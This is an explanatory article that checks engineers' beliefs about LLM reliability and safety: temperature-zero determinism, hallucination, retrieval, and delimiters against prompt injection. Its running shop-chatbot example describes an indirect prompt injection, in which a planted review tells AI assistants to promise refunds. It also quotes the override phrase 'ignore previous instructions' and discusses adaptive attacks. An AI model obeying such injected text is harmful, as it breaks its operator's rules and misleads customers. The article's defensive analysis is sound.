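# How accurate is practitioner folklore about LLM safety and reliability?

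## What do engineers commonly believe about LLM safety and reliability?

Engineers who build software on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, share several beliefs about what makes that software safe and reliable. They believe that wrapping a user's text in delimiters, such as triple quotes, prevents anything in it from hijacking the bot. They also believe that setting the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero makes the model always give the same answer to the same question. Other common beliefs are that a longer and more explicit system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, makes the product safer, and that telling the model it is an expert reduces its mistakes.

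These beliefs are folklore in the sense that practitioners pass them on without citations, in courses, engineering guides and interview question banks, but they can still be true. For example, GoodSpace's *LLM Interview Questions and Answers*, a guide for job candidates, says without a source that a system prompt has no separate channel into the model, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a widely used software library, confirms this. Guides disagree about whether a model's output is deterministic at temperature zero. The online guide *using llms* says it is, while GoodSpace's guide says it is only nearly so, and neither supports its claim with a measurement.

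A lot of software now depends on advice like this. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 GitHub count of 700,000 new projects that call an LLM, up 178% from the year before.

### From prompt to reply

*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, defines an LLM as a neural network that learns from large collections of text to predict what comes next. An LLM reads and writes tokens, units of text that are usually parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it produces a probability for every token that could follow. Chatbots produce all their output by repeating this step.

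Suppose a kitchen appliance shop runs a support chatbot. In a short system prompt, the shop's engineer has told the model to be polite, answer only from the shop's documents, and never promise a refund, because only staff can approve one. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks how long they have to return it. Before the model runs, the application searches the shop's files for relevant passages to give it, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search finds the returns policy, which allows 30 days for unwanted goods and 60 for damaged ones, and the kettle's product page, which includes customer reviews. The model's input now contains text from the engineer, the customer, the shop's policy team and members of the public who reviewed the kettle.

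The application joins all of it into a single text. Liang and colleagues describe a developer who does this for a travel-booking bot by writing the instructions as a string and concatenating the customer's database record into it.

Chat software makes the messages in a conversation look more separate than they are. The engineer's code sends a list of messages, each labelled system, user or assistant. As Hugging Face explains, a chat template converts that list into one token sequence, often with control tokens marking where each turn begins. For many models, the sequence ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes a reply because that is the likely continuation. If the engineer leaves this marker out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

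*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) puts the arrangement formally. Call the trusted text *s* and the untrusted text *u*. The application joins them into one sequence, *s*‖*u*. An embedding function *E* replaces every token with a vector, a list of *d* numbers, and the model *f* turns the whole list of vectors into a probability distribution over what to do next, whether that is writing a token or calling a tool:

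*f*(*E*(*s*‖*u*))

The same *E* handles both parts, so the word "refund" gets the same vector whether the engineer wrote it in a rule or a stranger wrote it in a review, and the vector has no tag showing who wrote it.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares LLMs with databases that use the query language SQL. A programmer can write an SQL query with marked slots for user input, and the database engine will then never treat what lands in a slot as a command. An LLM has no such slots. Developers train models to put the system message ahead of a conflicting user message, which changes how the models usually behave but does not enforce a separation between commands and user input.

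For this reason, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice but not as a hard security boundary. They add tokens to the sequence, which shifts the probabilities of the model's output. The size of that shift has to be measured because it can't be worked out from the architecture.

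In the shop, the model has the joined sequence and the first words of a reply, "You have". Suppose it gives "60" a probability of 0.80 and "30" a probability of 0.15, with the rest spread over the remaining tokens. (These figures are invented; GoodSpace puts a typical vocabulary at 32,000 to 250,000 tokens.) Temperature zero requests greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, here "60". At temperature one, the software draws a token in proportion to the probabilities, so about three customers in twenty would read the wrong deadline. Temperatures between zero and one make "60" more likely, and temperatures above one make the probabilities more even. The software adds the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until it chooses a stop token. If it chose "60", the customer reads that they have 60 days to return a damaged kettle.

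### Safety and reliability

A reliable chatbot gives correct, consistent answers and follows its instructions, while a safe one does no harm and resists misuse. If the shop's bot wrongly tells the customer 30 days, that is a failure of reliability. If one of the kettle reviews tells AI assistants reading the page to promise a full refund, and the bot does so, that is a failure of safety. This attack is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts the instruction in text the bot reads instead of messaging the bot directly.

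Safety and reliability need different evidence. Reliability is an average over ordinary requests, while an attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. If a shop's chatbot is told not to promise refunds but does so in 1 of every 100 conversations, most shops would call it fairly reliable. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts at those odds has a 63% chance of getting at least one promise of a refund (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a real attacker will do better by rewording the request after every refusal.

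The belief that a longer system prompt is safer confuses obedience on ordinary requests with resistance to attack. An engineer adds a rule, tries a handful of normal questions, sees the bot obey and concludes that the product is now harder to abuse, although nobody in the trial tried to break the rule. SHIFT ASIA's *8 LLM Production Challenges* recommends strict numbered rules, a block on phrases such as "ignore previous" and labelled sections as defences against prompt injection, alongside tighter permissions. A team that adopted the first three and saw its bot behave well for a month could easily make the same mistake, having learned very little about how well the bot resists attacks.

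### The beliefs to test

Some of these beliefs are common enough that people have publicly corrected them. *Beyond the Hype*, a list of ten misconceptions on a Springer Nature community site, includes the beliefs that LLMs are deterministic and that fine-tuning (training a model further on a smaller set of examples) fixes poor performance. Corrections can also become folklore if people repeat them without evidence, so they need the same checking as the beliefs they dispute.

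| Belief, in its strongest form | Concerns | What it would mean for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| At temperature zero, the same model returns the same text for the same prompt | Reliability | The kettle question gets an identical reply every time |
| A low temperature keeps a model from making things up | Reliability | The bot never invents a deadline |
| Retrieval keeps a model from making things up | Reliability | With the policy in the prompt, the bot states only what the policy contains |
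| Fine-tuning on the right documents keeps a model from making things up | Reliability | A model trained on the shop's files answers correctly from memory |
| Delimiters around untrusted text stop prompt injection | Safety | A review between markers cannot change what the bot does |
| A system prompt or an input filter enforces security rules | Safety | No customer can talk the bot into promising a refund |
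| A longer, more explicit system prompt makes a system safer | Both | Forty rules protect the shop better than four |
| An expert role, politeness, threats or "think step by step" make answers more reliable | Reliability | A bot with the role of returns specialist makes fewer errors |
| A model can catch mistakes in its own answers, or in another model's | Both | A second pass removes wrong deadlines and forbidden promises |
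| A model that passed its developer's safety tests stays safe in an application | Safety | The shop needs no safety tests of its own |

### What counts as a fair test

Each belief gets one of four verdicts. A belief *holds* if fair tests on current models find the promised effect at roughly the promised size. It *holds in part* if the effect is real but smaller than engineers suppose, or appears only with certain models, tasks or attackers. It is *false* if fair tests find no useful effect, or the opposite one. It is *untested* if nobody has published a test good enough to decide, so an untested belief may still be true. The claim that a practice "stops" attacks is literally false if even one gets through, but "holds in part" is the fairer verdict if the practice makes determined attackers succeed much less often.

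To test a belief fairly, we first have to state it in a way that could turn out to be false. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) distinguishes prompt engineering, the search for whatever wording works best on one model and task, from prompt science, which has to make falsifiable claims. "Delimiters work for us" belongs to prompt engineering, and no experiment could refute it. An experiment could refute the more specific claim that fewer prompt injections in reviews succeed when the prompt puts delimiters around the reviews and tells the model to treat the text between them as data. This is also the strongest form of the belief. A test that found no effect from quotation marks alone, with no explanation, would refute only a weak version.

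The test also needs a baseline that uses the same model, prompt and inputs without the practice. Suppose the shop adds delimiters in March and sees no successful injection by June. The delimiters may have worked, or no one may have attacked, or the model may have ignored the attacks anyway. The software developer Simon Willison remarked in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* (2023) that prompting is so new, non-deterministic and poorly documented that people easily assume a proposed fix works when it doesn't.

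One run can't show that a bot is reliable, because outputs can vary even when the input stays the same. If the bot gives a wrong deadline 5% of the time, an engineer who asks the kettle question ten times still has about a 60% chance of seeing no error. Engineers who repeat a test must also decide how many correct runs count as a pass. A bot that is right in seven of ten runs passes if the standard is a majority but fails if every answer must be right. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found that no single standard exists and that the choice has a large effect on how well a model appears to do. They also found that politeness improved performance in some cases and lowered it in others, with no good way to tell in advance. A trick's success on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the next.

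Security claims also need to be tested with an adaptive attack, which is adjusted to the particular defence it faces. Testing against a fixed list of known attacks mostly shows whether the defender has seen the list. David C warns against filters that block phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword them endlessly. Anyone testing the shop's bot should therefore know what defences it has, read its refusals and try again.

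Finally, the models have to be current, which rules out more of the published evidence than one might expect, because developers have changed how they train models since 2023. GoodSpace says, without giving a figure, that modern models prioritize system instructions far more reliably than early chat models did. If that is right, attack success rates measured in 2023 may overstate the current danger, though attackers have also had three years to improve.

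A prompt wording that engineers learned on one model version can stop working on the next. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept Claude Fable 5.1 from reasoning at length before it answered. In Anthropic's tests, the same line did not stop version 5.2 from reasoning first when effort, the setting for how deeply the model thinks, was at medium or above.

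Old findings that follow from models reading their input as a single token sequence should hold for as long as models read input that way. But how strongly a model responds to a phrase, a role or a rule depends on its training, so someone has to repeat old findings about this on the newer model.

Some models no longer let engineers change the temperature. According to AWS's reference page *Claude Fable 5*, requests to that model, released in June 2026, must set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it out. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* posted an error message rejecting a temperature of 0.2 because the model accepts only the default of 1. The change is harder to notice for customers who use Claude 5 Sonnet through OpenRouter, because the service ignores the temperature setting, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. An engineer can keep sending zero, get no error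 and believe that it has an effect. In the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer whose requests had begun to fail asked what people were now using instead of temperature zero when they needed "deterministic-ish" output.

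## Does temperature zero make a model's output repeatable?

On paper it does. For every token *i* in its vocabulary, a model computes a raw score called a logit, *z*ᵢ. The software then turns the logits into probabilities, using the temperature *T*:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose the shop's bot has written "You have 60 days" and two continuations are almost tied. The token "to", as in "to return it", has a logit of 12.00, and "from", as in "from delivery", has 11.99. All other tokens score so much lower that we can ignore them. If we divide one probability by the other, the sum in the denominator cancels and only the gap between the logits matters:

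*p*(to) / *p*(from) = exp(0.01/*T*)

At temperature one, "to" has a probability of 50.2% and "from" has 49.8%. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 only changes these to 52.5% and 47.5%, so an engineer who chose 0.1 as a cautious setting would still get these two tokens almost equally often. At 0.01, "to" has 73%, and at 0.001, "from" comes up about once in 22,000 draws. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the token with the highest logit approaches 100%, however small its lead.

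At temperature zero, the formula would divide by zero, so software skips the random draw and uses greedy decoding. Without a random step, the same prompt should give the same first token, which gives the same input for the second token, and so on to the end of the reply.

All of this assumes that the model computes the same logits every time. On a hosted model it often doesn't.

### Why the logits change between runs

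Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends on the order in which the numbers are added. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme case. In Python, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, because adding 0.1 to 1e20 leaves the stored value unchanged, while 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1. In another example from the post, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders produces 102 different totals, although their exact sum is zero.

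For example, a computer that kept only three significant digits could get two different answers when adding 1230, 4, 4 and 4, depending on how it grouped them. Adding from left to right, it would get 1234 and round to 1230, then do the same twice more and finish at 1230. Adding the numbers in pairs, it would get 1234, rounded to 1230, from the first pair and 8 from the second, then add these to get 1238 and round to 1240. An LLM does a huge number of additions like this for every token.

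Many engineers know that temperature zero is not fully repeatable, and they usually attribute this to the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the models. They say a GPU does thousands of calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. Some GPU programs do work that way, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that the programs that run an LLM normally don't. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the result was identical to the last bit each time, even though the test involved both rounding and parallel work.

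The order of the additions depends on other people's requests. A server handles several requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic on the chip, divide their sums according to the batch size. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can take one request and add its numbers from start to finish. In a small batch, that would leave cores idle, so a kernel may split each request's sum among several cores and combine the partial totals. With the three-digit computer's precision, a server would get 1230 when busy and 1240 when quiet from the same numbers.

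Standard kernels lack batch invariance, meaning that the result for a request can change with the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab showed this by multiplying one row of a matrix on its own and then as part of the full 2,048-row matrix. The two results for that row differed, although mathematically the other rows don't affect it.

The order of addition can also depend on how the server splits a prompt. Servers often cache their work on the start of a prompt so they can reuse it, which helps when every question comes with the same system prompt. Suppose a kernel handles text in blocks of 32 tokens and the prompt has 128. If it processes the whole prompt at once, it needs four blocks. If 80 tokens are already cached and the kernel handles them separately from the other 48, it needs three blocks for the first part and two for the second, and using five blocks instead of four changes the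 order of addition.

These tiny differences can reverse a near-tie. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that has no value between 11.9375 and 12. A rounding difference of one step there is six times the gap between the scores for "to" and "from", so either word could get the higher score. If the bot writes "from" instead of "to", that word becomes part of the input for every later word, so the rest of the reply can change too.

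Most choices are not so close. In the earlier example, where "60" had a probability of 0.80 and "30" had 0.15, the logits are 1.67 apart, and a rounding difference of a few hundredths can't reverse their order.

The usual explanation is therefore incomplete, and it can mislead engineers in practice. Servers that run models on ordinary processors have the same problem, and better kernels can remove it, so variation is not an unavoidable feature of GPUs. The explanation also leaves out the role of load. An engineer who sends the kettle question twenty times on a quiet evening may get twenty identical replies because the batches were all the same size, and then get different ones when the service is busy.

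### How much the output varies

Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". Only eight runs diverged there, so most of the 80 versions must have come from later near-ties. When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were the same.

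The experiment used one prompt and one model, so the figure of 80 is not a general rate. The experiment also shows how much randomness temperature zero removes. If each of those first 102 tokens had a 99% chance of being drawn at temperature one, only about 36% of runs would produce all 102.

Developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, found the same pattern on the much smaller Qwen3-8B. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports 50 trials for each test. Sending one prompt in batches of different sizes produced three or four distinct outputs. Batching prompts cut from the same long text at random produced up to 18. With batch-invariant kernels, every test produced only one distinct output.

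Changing the hardware can have a larger effect. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B under greedy decoding in bfloat16 varied by up to 9% depending on the number and type of GPUs and the batch size. The length of its responses differed by up to 9,000 tokens. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and an early rounding difference can change the rest of the chain. This matters to anyone comparing two models or two prompts, because a gain of a few points may come from running the second test on a different machine.

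### Same text, same answer, correct answer

"Repeatable" can mean that the bot returns exactly the same text each time, or only that it gives the same answer, possibly in different words. For example, "You have 60 days to return it" and "You have 60 days from delivery" are different texts that give the same deadline. Output can be repeatable in both senses and still be wrong, as when a bot tells every customer with a damaged kettle "30 days" and the correct deadline is 60.

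*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on eight multiple-choice tasks, with and without worked examples in the prompt. It ran every combination ten times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. On some tasks, accuracy in the best run was 5 to 15 percentage points higher than in the worst.

The researchers also introduced two measures of agreement. TARr@10, the total agreement rate for raw output, is the share of questions on which all ten responses match character for character. TARa@10 is the share on which all ten give the same answer once a program has extracted it from the text, so "The answer is a)" matches "a) is the answer". Some of their results with worked examples in the prompt were:

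| Model and task | Same text in all ten runs (TARr@10) | Same answer in all ten runs (TARa@10) | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, logical deduction | 36.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, spotting a joke edit of a band or film name | 0% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 0% | 50% | 69% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 76% | 89% | 38% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 0% | 7% | 31.5% |

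On the logical deduction task, GPT-4o almost always settled on the same answer but phrased it differently on most questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo was far more consistent than GPT-4o in college mathematics and much less accurate. An engineer who judged the two by repeatability would have chosen the worse mathematician. (Whether a low temperature makes answers more accurate is a separate question.)

The paper's abstract also mentions a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst possible performance, but no model's score moved that far between two runs. For the best possible score, the researchers counted a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right. For the worst, they counted it as wrong if any run got it wrong.

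All five models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Longer outputs agreed less often, in both text and answer, and this pattern is more likely to last because every extra token is another chance for a near-tie. Atil and colleagues were only guessing at why the hosted models varied, but they suspected the techniques that servers use to run faster. When they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without those techniques, the output was deterministic.

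For the shop, it is usually enough that the answer stays the same, even if the wording changes. A customer doesn't care whether the sentence ends in "to return it" or "from delivery". But an automated test that compares the whole reply with a saved copy will fail over harmless changes in wording, and a program that expects a fixed phrase may break. It is better to extract the deadline and compare that over several runs.

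### Seeds and deterministic servers

Some services let engineers set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of pseudo-random numbers the software uses for its draws. At temperature zero the software makes no draws, so a seed has no effect. Above zero, a seed helps make output repeatable, but it can't stop the probabilities from shifting. Suppose the software picks "to" whenever its random number is below that token's probability, 0.5025, and the seed makes the number 0.502. If a change in batch size lowers the probability to 0.5015, the software now picks "from" with the same seed.

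Providers differ on what fixing the seed does. Google Cloud promises only a "best effort" to repeat a response and warns that "Deterministic output isn't guaranteed". NVIDIA's documentation for the model Kimi K3 tells developers that fixing the seed "will reproduce the same results" if all other parameters stay constant. NVIDIA's claim is too strong as a general rule for hosted models, since Atil and colleagues fixed the seed throughout and still saw variation.

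Engineers who run their own models can get more repeatable output. Thinking Machines Lab released its batch-invariant kernels with a demonstration of a deterministic mode for vLLM, an open-source serving program. SGLang, another such program, has had a deterministic mode since version 0.5.3, and engineers can turn it on with a single option when they start the server.

Both deterministic versions are slower than normal operation. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a standard vLLM server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The deterministic version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after the researchers improved one kernel. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34% with SGLang's two faster options and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducible experiments. In September 2025, SGLang's mode worked only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token,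 running on one GPU or split across two.

SGLang's version also makes output repeatable above temperature zero. For each possible token, it adds a random number *g*ᵢ, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to *z*ᵢ/*T*, then picks the token with the largest sum. This selects each token with exactly the probability *p*ᵢ that the temperature formula gives. Because the software computes the random numbers from the seed, the same prompt and seed always give the same text. An engineer can therefore vary the wording by changing the seed, and still reproduce any reply exactly by reusing its prompt and seed.

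Another approach is to make the rounding errors smaller. The NeurIPS paper proposes LayerCast, which stores a model's parameters in 16 bits to save memory but does all the calculations in 32. Far fewer gaps are then small enough for rounding to reverse, but the order of addition can still vary.

Even a deterministic server gives repeatable output only while its setup stays the same. A new GPU or a new version of the underlying software can change the results, so a team that needs to reproduce a reply next year has to record both, along with the exact model and prompt.

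The belief that temperature zero makes the same model return the same text for the same prompt *holds in part*. The setting removes the deliberate randomness, which causes most of the variation at ordinary temperatures, and a self-hosted model with batch-invariant kernels can give exactly repeatable output. On an ordinary hosted service, identical output is not guaranteed, especially for long replies. GoodSpace's description of temperature zero as nearly deterministic fits the evidence better than the unqualified claim in *using llms*.

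### Models that no longer accept the setting

Anthropic has been withdrawing the temperature parameter. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.7 has returned an error since April 2026 if a request sets the temperature to anything other than its default. Claude Opus 4.8 has done the same since its release on May 28, and Claude Sonnet 5 since June 30. On August 20 Anthropic removed the parameter from its Python library, so code that uses it with the new version fails before sending a request.

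In its migration guide for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tells customers who had set the temperature to zero for determinism that "it never guaranteed identical outputs on prior models". Many of these customers therefore lost less than they thought when the setting was withdrawn.

OpenAI restricted the setting in stages. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* states that the model accepts a temperature only when the engineer turns reasoning off, and returns an error otherwise. Older GPT-5 models reject the parameter altogether. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists temperature among the unsupported parameters and tells developers who had turned reasoning off to use the "low" reasoning setting. The same list includes the option to see token probabilities, so an engineer can no longer check whether two replies diverged at a near-tie between tokens.

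Google deprecated the temperature setting on July 21, 2026, the day it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Citing Google's migration guide, Schmalbach reports in *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature* that both models ignore the setting. Jacey (2026), in *Gemini 3.6 Flash Migration*, lists five changes that developers have to make for the new models, one of which concerns temperature. Missing any of the other four produces an error, but a request with temperature zero still goes through without one.

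Since October 8, Google has automatically sent requests for the older Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which ignores the temperature setting. If an application still requests the old model at temperature zero, that setting no longer has any effect, even though its engineers changed nothing.

The withdrawal is not universal. NVIDIA's service for Kimi K3 still takes any temperature from 0 to 1, though it recommends 1.0.

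If a model no longer has a temperature setting, batch-invariant kernels alone would not make its replies repeatable, because it still draws tokens at random. The maker would also have to offer a working seed. A shop that needs every customer to read an identical returns notice can have staff approve one reply, then send that saved text whenever the question comes up. If only the deadline has to be the same, ordinary code can look it up in the returns policy and insert it into the model's reply.

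## Do low temperature, retrieval and fine-tuning stop a model from making things up?

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. If the shop's bot has no returns policy in its prompt, it may still tell a customer "You have 30 days", because many shops allow 30 days and that makes the sentence likely. Interview guides and courses recommend a low temperature, retrieval or fine-tuning to prevent this. Whether these methods work depends on why models hallucinate.

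### Why models make things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination starts in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. A model that has read enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns. No pattern predicts a person's birthday, so the model must guess any date it hasn't learned. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

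They prove a link between writing true statements and the simpler task of sorting true statements from false ones. Any model can do the sorting if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. On a test set that is half true and half false, the theorem is:

err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here err is the probability that the model writes something false, and err_sort is the share of statements it sorts wrongly. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false statements it could make. *δ* is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total the training text gives them. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny, and pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero. If a model sorts birthdays no better than chance, err_sort is one half, and nearly every birthday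 it writes will be wrong.

For facts without a pattern, the theory also gives a minimum rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. (The share of facts seen once is an estimate of how much remains unseen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.)

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks reward guessing, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%, so it would rank below o4-mini on a leaderboard that counted only right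 answers.

The same scoring can discourage developers from adopting a fix. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the theory published in *Nature* in 2026, had GPT-5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the answers differed. Its scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, but right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%.

Newer models still differ a lot in how often they guess. Live in the Future, a blog, lists hallucination rates on the AA-Omniscience benchmark of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, both from spring 2026. These rates show how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, out of the questions it didn't answer correctly. They can't be shares of all the questions, since GPT-5.5 also got 57% right.

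### Low temperature

Suppose the bot has no policy to read and gives "30 days" a probability of 0.6 and the correct "60 days" 0.4. At a temperature of 1, 60% of customers get the wrong deadline. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities before rescaling them, which raises the error rate to 69%. With greedy decoding, every customer gets the wrong deadline.

If the model instead gives the correct answer a probability of 60%, greedy decoding is always right and sampling at temperature one is wrong 40% of the time. A low temperature therefore helps on questions where the model's most probable answer is correct, and hurts on the rest.

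We should expect greedy decoding to be slightly more accurate than sampling over many questions. If a model assigns its top answer a probability of 0.6 on a set of two-answer questions, and that answer is right 60% of the time, greedy decoding gets 60% of them right and sampling gets 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If the probability is 0.99 and the top answer is right 99% of the time, greedy decoding gets 99% right and sampling gets 98%.

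Experiments have mostly found the effect of temperature too small to notice. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models a 100-question multiple-choice exam, with ten attempts at each question, at temperatures from 0 to 1. No model's accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount. Most models became slightly less accurate as the temperature rose, which fits the arithmetic, but the exam was too short to confirm so small a difference. Above a temperature of 1, GPT-3.5's text became incoherent, and its accuracy reached zero at about 1.6.

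*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) seems to contradict this, reporting that accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose in every model tested, by more than 60% in some cases for small models. But the experiment used only questions that the models had already answered correctly. A low temperature helps on those questions, and excluding the rest left no wrong answers that sampling could have corrected.

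*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer test, using difficult legal, medical, research and coding questions, each with two follow-ups. On the legal, medical and research questions, models must cite a source for each claim, and an LLM judge checks whether the source exists and supports it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60.0% at temperature zero and 59.6% at temperature one. GLM-4.7, an open-weight model, had rates of 77.1% and 77.5%.

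*Grounded Optimization* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-nano on rewriting personal documents and counted 62 errors at temperature zero and 45 at temperature one. With the paper's defences against hallucination switched on, the counts were 3 and 6. The number of errors varied so much between documents that neither difference between temperatures is good evidence of an effect.

The largest of these experiments, Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), tested 35 open-weight models on questions about supplied documents. Temperature zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. A higher temperature was best for avoiding invented answers in 53% of the combinations. But Roig compared zero with three higher settings, so one of those three would come out best about 75% of the time if temperature made no difference. Roig's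 conclusion that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models is therefore too strong.

Roig has better evidence of a different problem, which is that greedy decoding sometimes traps a model in a loop when the input is very long. The most probable next token keeps continuing the repetition, and no random draw breaks it. When Llama 3.1 8B was given 128,000 tokens, 14% of its responses ran to the length limit at temperature zero, compared with 2% at temperature one. In its guidance for Gemini 3, quoted by Fan and colleagues, Google warns that temperatures below 1.0 may cause looping or worse performance.

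A low temperature doesn't stop a model from making things up. Between zero and one, the setting makes little difference to how often current models hallucinate, although temperatures well above one can ruin an answer. The belief that it does may survive because a low temperature makes output more consistent, and an engineer who sees the same answer ten times may assume it is correct. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) points out that the setting can't supply a fact that the model lacks or correct one that it learned wrongly.

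### Retrieval

Retrieval addresses the cause of made-up answers by giving the model facts it may never have learned. The retrieved passages make the right answer more probable, but the model can still make something up, because the tokens of a made-up answer keep some probability. Some guides promise much more, such as Job Interviews' *What is the role of 'retrieval-augmented generation' in reducing hallucinations*, whose sample answer wrongly says that the model "cannot generate information absent from the retrieved data".

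Retrieval can fail in the search or in the reply. The shop's search might return an old policy, or only the kettle's product page, leaving the model without the current deadline. Even with the right policy, the model might use the 30-day rule for unwanted goods instead of the 60-day rule for damaged ones. If the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions and the model reports it correctly 95% of the time, customers get a properly supported answer 85.5% of the time. A perfect model would raise that only to 90%, so a team that keeps upgrading its model may need to improve its search instead.

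Roig's experiment tests the model separately from the search step by putting the documents directly in the prompt. Roig generated the documents from a database, so the right answers were known, and included questions about people and things the documents never mentioned. With 32,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the ordinary single-document questions correctly but invented answers to 50% of the unanswerable ones. GLM 4.5 Air answered 91% of the ordinary questions correctly and invented answers to only 3% of the unanswerable ones. With each of the 35 models at its best temperature, the best model invented answers 1.19% of the time and the median model about 25%.

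An engineer who tests the shop's bot only on questions the policy covers would therefore miss this weakness. If a customer asks about the warranty on a toaster the shop has never sold, for example, the bot should say it has no information.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) tested legal research tools whose makers had advertised retrieval as a way of "eliminating" or avoiding hallucinations. The study was preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to their plan before collecting results. Its questions included bar exam problems and questions about changes in the law. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters still each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, though less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose chatbot without the same legal databases.

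Those products are now more than two years old. Fan and colleagues measured the effect of web search on two leading models from late 2025:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, without search → with search | GPT-5.2-thinking, without search → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
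| Coding | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

The coding figures are the percentage of responses that contain a hallucination, while the other figures are the percentage of individual claims that are hallucinated. The questions are deliberately hard, so an ordinary support bot should hallucinate less. Search still helped a great deal in most subjects, though in two cases it didn't help at all.

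On the research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a wrong or nonexistent reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. But the share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues attribute the remaining unsupported claims partly to PDF papers that the models found links to but couldn't open. A link to a real page is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

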